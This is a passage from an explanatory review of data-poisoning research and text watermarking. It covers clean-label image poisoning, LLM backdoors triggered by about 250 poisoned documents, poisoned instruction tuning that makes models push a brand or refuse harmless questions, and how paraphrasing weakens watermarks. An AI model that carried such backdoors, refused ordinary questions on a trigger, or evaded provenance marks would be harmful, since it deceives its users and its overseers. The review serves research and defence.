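Geiping and colleagues proved that the target's loss for the false label keeps falling if training steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned. The second condition is demanding, because the attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of parameters and the victim's network passes through many others during training. But in the training run they measured, the alignment stayed positive to the end with poisoned data and turned negative with clean data.

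On ImageNet, they changed 0.05% of the training images (more than 500) by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. A standard network trained from scratch on the altered dataset gave the target image the attacker's label 80% of the time. The attack was weaker against Cloud AutoML, where the false label was the top prediction in only one of five runs, even with changes of up to 32 levels.

### The group's own correction

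These success rates come from experiments with different networks, datasets and limits on the poisons. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), the Maryland group reran several attacks under the same conditions, usually with 100 trials each. Feature collision worked well in a setting close to its original one, with 50 poisons and every layer trainable, but small changes to the test made it fail.

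| Test of feature collision | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Close to the original setting | 92% |
| Same, with random crops and flips during training | 51% |
| Same, with the target image mirrored | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, retrained last layer, network known to the attacker | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, retrained last layer, network unknown | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 benchmark, network trained from scratch | 1.33% |

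The rerun's 92% is well above the 60% in the original paper, perhaps because the rerun used more epochs and a higher learning rate. The mirrored image matters most for attacks in the physical world, where a camera never captures a car or a face in exactly the same way twice. An attack that fails when the image is flipped is unlikely to work from a new angle or in different light.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some poisoned images meant to look clean had visibly been altered. The formula for feature collision discourages large changes but sets no limit on them, and in one case it made a picture of a cat unrecognisable. Their benchmark therefore limits changes to 8 brightness levels per pixel.

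Witches' Brew did better, succeeding in 26% of trials on networks trained from scratch with 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Geiping and colleagues report 30% on the same benchmark, or 41% when they made the poisons with six networks of three different designs. Networks are also still vulnerable when only the last layer is retrained. Bullseye Polytope, another team's refinement of the surrounding attack, succeeded 85% of the time in that setting when the attacker knew the network. The correction therefore casts much more doubt on feature collision than on the overall threat of poisoning.

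Schwarzschild and colleagues also cast doubt on the usual measure of an attacker's power, the percentage of training data that the attacker can change. When they kept this at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed considerably without any consistent trend. Feature collision succeeded more often than the convex polytope attack at some sizes and less often at others. Comparing two papers that both poison 1% of their data can therefore be meaningless if their datasets differ in size.

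### Two hundred and fifty documents

A much larger experiment on language models gives another reason to distrust percentages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They gave larger models more text, as is normal, but fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

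With 250 poisoned documents, every size of model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training text, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

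This is strong evidence that large training sets don't dilute a backdoor of this kind, but it doesn't confirm the clean-label results. The attacker here can write anything, and a person who opened one of the documents would see the gibberish at once. The attacker must also get the trigger into the later prompt, whereas the Maryland attacks work on an unaltered target. Producing gibberish is also a low-stakes behaviour, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

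They also tested a more seriously harmful attack, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they were followed by a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. This pattern may not hold for clean-label image poisoning. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept poisons at 1% of the dataset, so larger datasets contained more of them. If the number of poisons were what mattered, the attacks should have succeeded more often as the dataset grew, but the researchers saw no steady rise.

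### Poisoned instructions and captions

The Maryland group has extended its clean-label work to text. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) poisoned the question-and-answer examples that teach a language model to follow instructions. They had another language model answer questions with an added instruction, such as to mention McDonald's, then paired each answer with the original question, leaving out the added instruction. Models trained on this data worked the brand into unrelated answers, and one listed McDonald's among Sweden's most famous companies. In a second attack, models learned to refuse harmless questions, such as how aeroplanes fly, and give plausible excuses.

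Shu and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of 52,000 examples (at least 520). The brand appeared more often as the poisoned share grew, and larger models of the same family were more susceptible. Perplexity would have been little help in filtering out the poisoned examples. It averaged 3.90 for the clean answers, 4.86 for those with the brand and 3.68 for the refusals, which were more predictable than the originals. However, "clean-label" is a weaker requirement here than it is for images, because the answer takes the place of the label and only has to be fluent, meaningful and relevant to the question. A polite refusal to answer an easy question meets that requirement, but a careful reviewer would still find it odd.

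In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used the idea behind Poison Frogs to attack models that answer questions about pictures. They altered photographs of Joe Biden so that the model's vision component gave them nearly the same features as photographs of Donald Trump, and paired them with accurate captions that named Biden. A model fine-tuned on these pairs learned to connect Trump's features with Biden's name. With 50 poisons added to 3,500 clean examples, it misnamed Trump in more than 95% of new photographs. The attack also made a model mistake a car's "check engine" light for the low-fuel light more than 80% of the time.

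Those tests used photographs that were not used to make the poisons. Shadowcast therefore avoids the worst weakness of feature collision, its dependence on one exact image. As with feature collision, the vision component stays fixed during fine-tuning, and the attacker in the main tests has a copy of it. Poisons made with a different model were weaker but still worked in most cases.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to describe junk food as healthy and playing video games as good for children's physical health. The video game result is less striking because the clean model's output already did this about half the time. The attack remained largely effective after image compression and random cropping, but Xu and colleagues did not test any defence designed to stop poisoning.

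### Defences and what they cost

Feature collision leaves a clear trace because a poison labelled "frog" sits among aeroplanes in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that removes a training image if its label isn't the most common one among its k nearest neighbours. If k is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't outnumber the genuine images among those neighbours. The filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and only 0.6% of the clean images, with no loss of accuracy compared with the other filters tested. Against the convex polytope attack, it caught nearly all the poisons but discarded 4.3% of the clean images.

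Peri and colleagues concluded that their defence could nullify the clean-label attacks then known. This held for about a year, until Witches' Brew introduced poisons that are spread through feature space much like clean images. Geiping and colleagues found that filters did little better than chance at detecting them. The earlier filter had detected a side effect of one attack method that the next method didn't have. Athalye and colleagues had found the same pattern in defences against adversarial examples.

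Randomly cropping and flipping training images takes almost no extra computation and, as the benchmark found, weakens several attacks. But an attacker can prepare for this defense by applying similar crops and flips while making the poisons. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the defense cut the success rate of Witches' Brew from 100% to 32.5%, and the rate recovered to 91% when Geiping and colleagues prepared the poisons this way.

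Differential privacy limits how much a few examples can influence the model, without trying to identify the poisoned ones. During training, it limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise. Geiping and colleagues found that this worked against Witches' Brew, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by more than 20 percentage points. Few developers would accept that loss to stop an attack on a single image.

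The group's remaining defence adapts adversarial training. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) poison their own data throughout training. They split each minibatch in two, treat one part as stand-in targets with false labels, and run a poisoning attack on the other. The network then trains on both parts with their correct labels, so it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons. The attack takes five steps per minibatch, compared with 250 in Witches' Brew. It can be shorter because the defender attacks the actual network at its current stage of training, while a real attacker must use a substitute.

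Geiping and colleagues report that this defence withstands adaptive attacks, works against backdoors as well as targeted poisoning, and loses less accuracy than differential privacy or ordinary adversarial training. The extra attack steps slow training, a problem that the free method had removed for adversarial examples. The defender must also choose in advance how large a change to guard against, and the defence does not cover poisons that exceed this limit.

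## Marking and recognising machine-written text

Even a model that nobody has attacked can cause trouble, for example when a student hands in its essay or a spammer fills a website with its prose. Developers who collect training text online also collect other models' output. The Maryland group has tried two ways of recognising such text. One is to hide a mark in the text as the model generates it, and the other is to look for signs of machine writing in unmarked text.

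### The green list

The group's text watermark changes only the way the software draws each token from the model's probabilities, so the model needs no retraining. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, give the procedure for each new token:

1. A hash function turns the previous token into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token.
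2. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a bonus δ to the model's score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

The conversion uses exponentials, so a bonus of δ multiplies a green token's weight by $e^\delta$, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. If "panda" and "lion" are equally likely and only "panda" is green, the bonus raises the probability of "panda" from 50% to 88%. But after "Barack", a model may give "Obama" a probability of 99%. Even if "Obama" is red and every other token is green, its probability only falls to 93%. A simpler version of the watermark bans red tokens. The detector then needs only 16 tokens, but the model can't write "Barack Obama" when "Obama" is red.

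The detector repeats the first two steps for each token in a text and counts the green ones. It needs the hash function and the random number generator but not the model. Someone who writes without knowing the lists should use green tokens at a rate of about γ, so the detector computes

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $G$ is the number of green tokens among $T$. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones by chance. If it contains 80, z is 30/6.12 = 4.9, which chance would produce about once in two million texts. If someone edits the text until only 65 green tokens are left, z falls to 2.45, which is weak evidence. But if the same share of green tokens continues for 800 tokens, there are 260 where chance predicts 200, and z is 4.9 again.

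Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly set the threshold at z = 4, which gives a theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. This rate assumes that each token is an independent draw, which isn't true when a text repeats itself. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a biography that uses the full name fifty times has fifty green tokens from a single chance result. Counting each repeated pair only once corrects for this.

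### Predictable text and the cost in quality

A watermark needs choices to work on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the available choice at each position with what they call spike entropy:

$$S = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + c\,p_k}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\gamma)(\alpha-1)}{1+(\alpha-1)\gamma}, \qquad \alpha = e^{\delta}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for token $k$. $S$ is smallest when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. If its average over the text is $S^*$, the expected number of green tokens is at least

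$$\frac{\gamma\alpha}{1+(\alpha-1)\gamma}\,T\,S^*$$

For 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, this bound is 100 for completely predictable text, which is no better than chance, and about 176 when all tokens are equally likely. News-style text from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, had an average spike entropy of 0.807, so the expected count is at least 142. The measured average was 159.5, above the threshold of about 128.

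The group then ran the detector on about 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens for each setting:

| Bonus δ | Green share γ | Detected at z = 4 | Detected at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% |

Most of the texts the detector missed were predictable, such as a sports report full of dates and times or a passage the model had memorised from its training data. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the detector caught every text outside the least varied quarter. It flagged no human text in any of these settings, but a test on about 500 texts can't confirm a false-positive rate as low as 3 in 100,000, which comes from the formula.

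A larger bonus makes the mark easier to detect but leads the model to choose words it otherwise wouldn't. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the loss of quality as perplexity under a larger model, OPT-2.7B, and found that a small green list (γ = 0.1) gave the best compromise. The loss nearly disappeared with beam search, which compares several continuations before choosing one. With eight continuations and δ = 2, the average z passed 5 within 35 tokens. They also proved that the expected surprise per token, averaged over random lists, rises by a factor of at most $1+(\alpha-1)\gamma$, where $\alpha = e^{\delta}$. For γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 that factor is 2.6, so the guarantee is loose. Perplexity is also a crude substitute for a reader's opinion, since dull and repetitive text scores well on it.

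### After editing

People who copy machine-written text often change it, sometimes to hide where it came from. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, argue that a paraphrase almost always keeps some phrases from the original, and the tokens in those phrases keep their colours. If green tokens are still a fraction ε more common than chance, the number of tokens needed to reach a given z is

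$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}$$

In the earlier example, 65 green tokens instead of 50 means ε = 0.3, and reaching z = 4 takes about 530 tokens. If heavier editing cut ε to 0.1, it would take 4,800 tokens. Most student essays are shorter than that, so a watermark that is detectable given enough text can still be undetectable in practice.

The group tested this on text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random human one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was above 0.999 for unedited text. Paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or by Dipper, a model built for the task, lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens. For texts that started at 600 tokens, it stayed above 0.9, even though GPT-3.5 cut them to about 300. An AUC of 0.9 is weak evidence of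 good performance at the very low false positive rates that an accusation of cheating calls for.

People removed the watermark better than either model did. Fourteen graduate students rewrote watermarked answers to try to defeat the detector, with $100 gift certificates for the best performers. The detector still found the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

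Mixing watermarked passages into human writing makes the watermark harder to detect. For 600-token documents in which a quarter of the tokens are watermarked, Kirchenbauer and colleagues report an AUC above 0.95 in their introduction but below 0.85 in their results. The two figures may refer to different detectors or to different ways of splitting the watermarked text. An improved detector, WinMax, searches for the stretch of text with the highest z-score instead of averaging over the whole document. It did much better than whole-document averaging when only 10% of the text was watermarked.

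The main alternative to watermarking was retrieval, in which a company stores everything its model writes and searches the archive for a match. Retrieval did as well as or better than the watermark on machine paraphrases, but worse on mixed documents, where added human text makes the match less close. Many users would also dislike having all their output stored.

### Limits of detection

Sadasivan and colleagues, another Maryland team, argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that every detector must get worse as machine text becomes more like human text. They measured the difference with the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 when two sources produce texts with identical probabilities and 1 when they never produce the same text. Even the best possible detector satisfies

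$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

At TV = 0.1, the limit is 0.595, barely better than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues, also from Maryland, replied that this limit applies to a single sample. Unless the two sources are identical, collections of samples become easier to tell apart as they grow, and detection eventually succeeds. Both results are correct. Larger collections help a platform that can examine hundreds of posts from one account, but not a teacher who has only one essay. A watermark is designed to increase TV, so Sadasivan and colleagues' limit matters most after someone has paraphrased the text.

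Someone who could reproduce the watermark's pattern could make an innocent person's writing look machine-written. A secret key in the hash function makes this forgery harder, as does choosing the lists from several previous tokens instead of one. But with a longer context, edits erase the watermark faster. If five tokens determine each list, changing one of them adds an expected 2.5 red tokens at γ = 0.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using two or three tokens, or a more elaborate rule that avoids most of this weakness.

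The watermark also can't help detect text from models whose owners don't use it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assumed that freely available models would be much weaker than the watermarked one, since anyone with an equally good unmarked model would have no reason to remove a mark. Someone who runs an open model also controls the software that draws the tokens, so they can leave the watermark out.

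### Binoculars

For unmarked text, the group developed Binoculars, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues published in 2024. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but perplexity alone misleads when the detector can't see the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer looks improbable to a model that doesn't know about the request. Binoculars corrects for this by dividing by a second score:

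$$B = \frac{\log \text{PPL}}{\log \text{X-PPL}}$$

The numerator is the log-perplexity of the text under one language model. The denominator, the log of the cross-perplexity, measures how improbable one model rates the predictions of a second, closely related model at each point in the same text. The capybara raises both, so the ratio changes much less than perplexity does. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

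Hans and colleagues report that the Binoculars detector caught over 90% of ChatGPT texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on any ChatGPT output. Dugan and colleagues tested it independently in RAID, a 2024 benchmark, and found it among the better detectors at low false positive rates. However, it missed far more text when the generating software discouraged repeated words. The models that generated RAID's texts are now at least two years old, so the benchmark's results are weak evidence about detecting text from current models.

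Both methods make errors on memorised text. The watermark detector misses it because the model had no real choice of words. Binoculars can mistake a famous human text, such as the US Constitution, for machine writing because language models predict it so well. This is a serious weakness in a tool that might be used to support accusations, and Binoculars has no formula like the one for z to estimate its false positives.

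### Marks that leave the probabilities unchanged

The green list makes some tokens more likely than they were under the model's original probabilities. Another family of watermarks, which began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose tokens. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens give every token $k$ a number $r_k$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest $r_k^{1/p_k}$. Across random keys, each token is chosen with exactly its original probability $p_k$. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that the chosen tokens have unusually high ones.

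Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermark, published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses tokens through a knockout tournament. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, and random scores that depend on a key decide which candidate wins each round. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google DeepMind used the watermark on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

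Detection in these schemes still relies on a statistical test. The online demonstration in Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) estimates how often a match to the key as close as the text's would occur by chance. It uses only 100 random permutations so that it runs quickly in a web browser, and the estimate is therefore coarse.

A watermark that leaves a model's word probabilities "unchanged" does so only on average over the possible keys. Xiang Li, first author of the paper on OpenAI's watermark, gave a simplified example to the Chinese science reporter 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. A model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average stays at 50%. But a company uses one particular key, and in some schemes the key and the context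 together fully determine the word, so asking the same question twice may produce the same answer.

Newer methods try to restore this variety. OpenAI's textGrain measures the lost randomness as entropy and keeps that loss within a set limit. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a scheme with two keys. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from the French AI company Mistral, describes one with several hidden sets of keys. Mistral reports that its detector catches 91% to 95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

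The Maryland group applied a related idea to images in Tree-Ring (2023). A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of rings in the frequencies of the starting noise, and its detector runs the process backwards to recover the pattern. The group also contributed to WAVES (2024), a set of stress tests for image watermarks that exposed weaknesses earlier tests had missed, including some in Tree-Ring.

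### Marking in law and industry

Text watermarks moved from research into widespread use in 2026, largely because of the EU AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The law lets providers choose the method, but a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in June to help companies comply, requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens.

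Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral have developed or adopted text watermarks, but none uses the green list. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 (Every, *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*). Anthropic uses a version of the same method in its Claude models worldwide, because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models, including several released before August. Some older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the sampling settings.

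OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that it would become the default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Developers who use OpenAI's API can switch it on anywhere. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector identified the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, as expected for more predictable text. The shortest texts that the code covers will therefore often escape detection even if nobody edits them.

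Editing remains the larger problem. In OpenAI's tests on passages of 400 tokens, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%, according to 樊. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' more hopeful results don't contradict these figures, because they tested a different watermark and a different kind of rewriting. Together, the results show how much robustness depends on the length of the text and the type of edit.

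A false positive rate of 1% is also too high for many uses. If ChatGPT wrote 50 of 1,000 essays and the detector catches 95% of them, it correctly flags about 48 essays and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 950, so roughly one flag in six is wrong. A correct flag may mislead too. Anthropic warns that a person's own writing can carry Claude's mark after Claude proofreads or translates it.

Some users objected that watermarks must make writing worse. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the code therefore exempts. For schemes that preserve the probabilities on average, the mathematics and Google DeepMind's tests both support the companies on this point. The green list has no such guarantee, which may help explain why the companies chose other methods.

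Most readers still can't check a text themselves, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector. Anthropic offers access to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and to some companies that must check their own output. A public detector would be more useful to ordinary readers, but it would also let people test whether their edits had removed the mark. The code requires companies to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try each one in turn.
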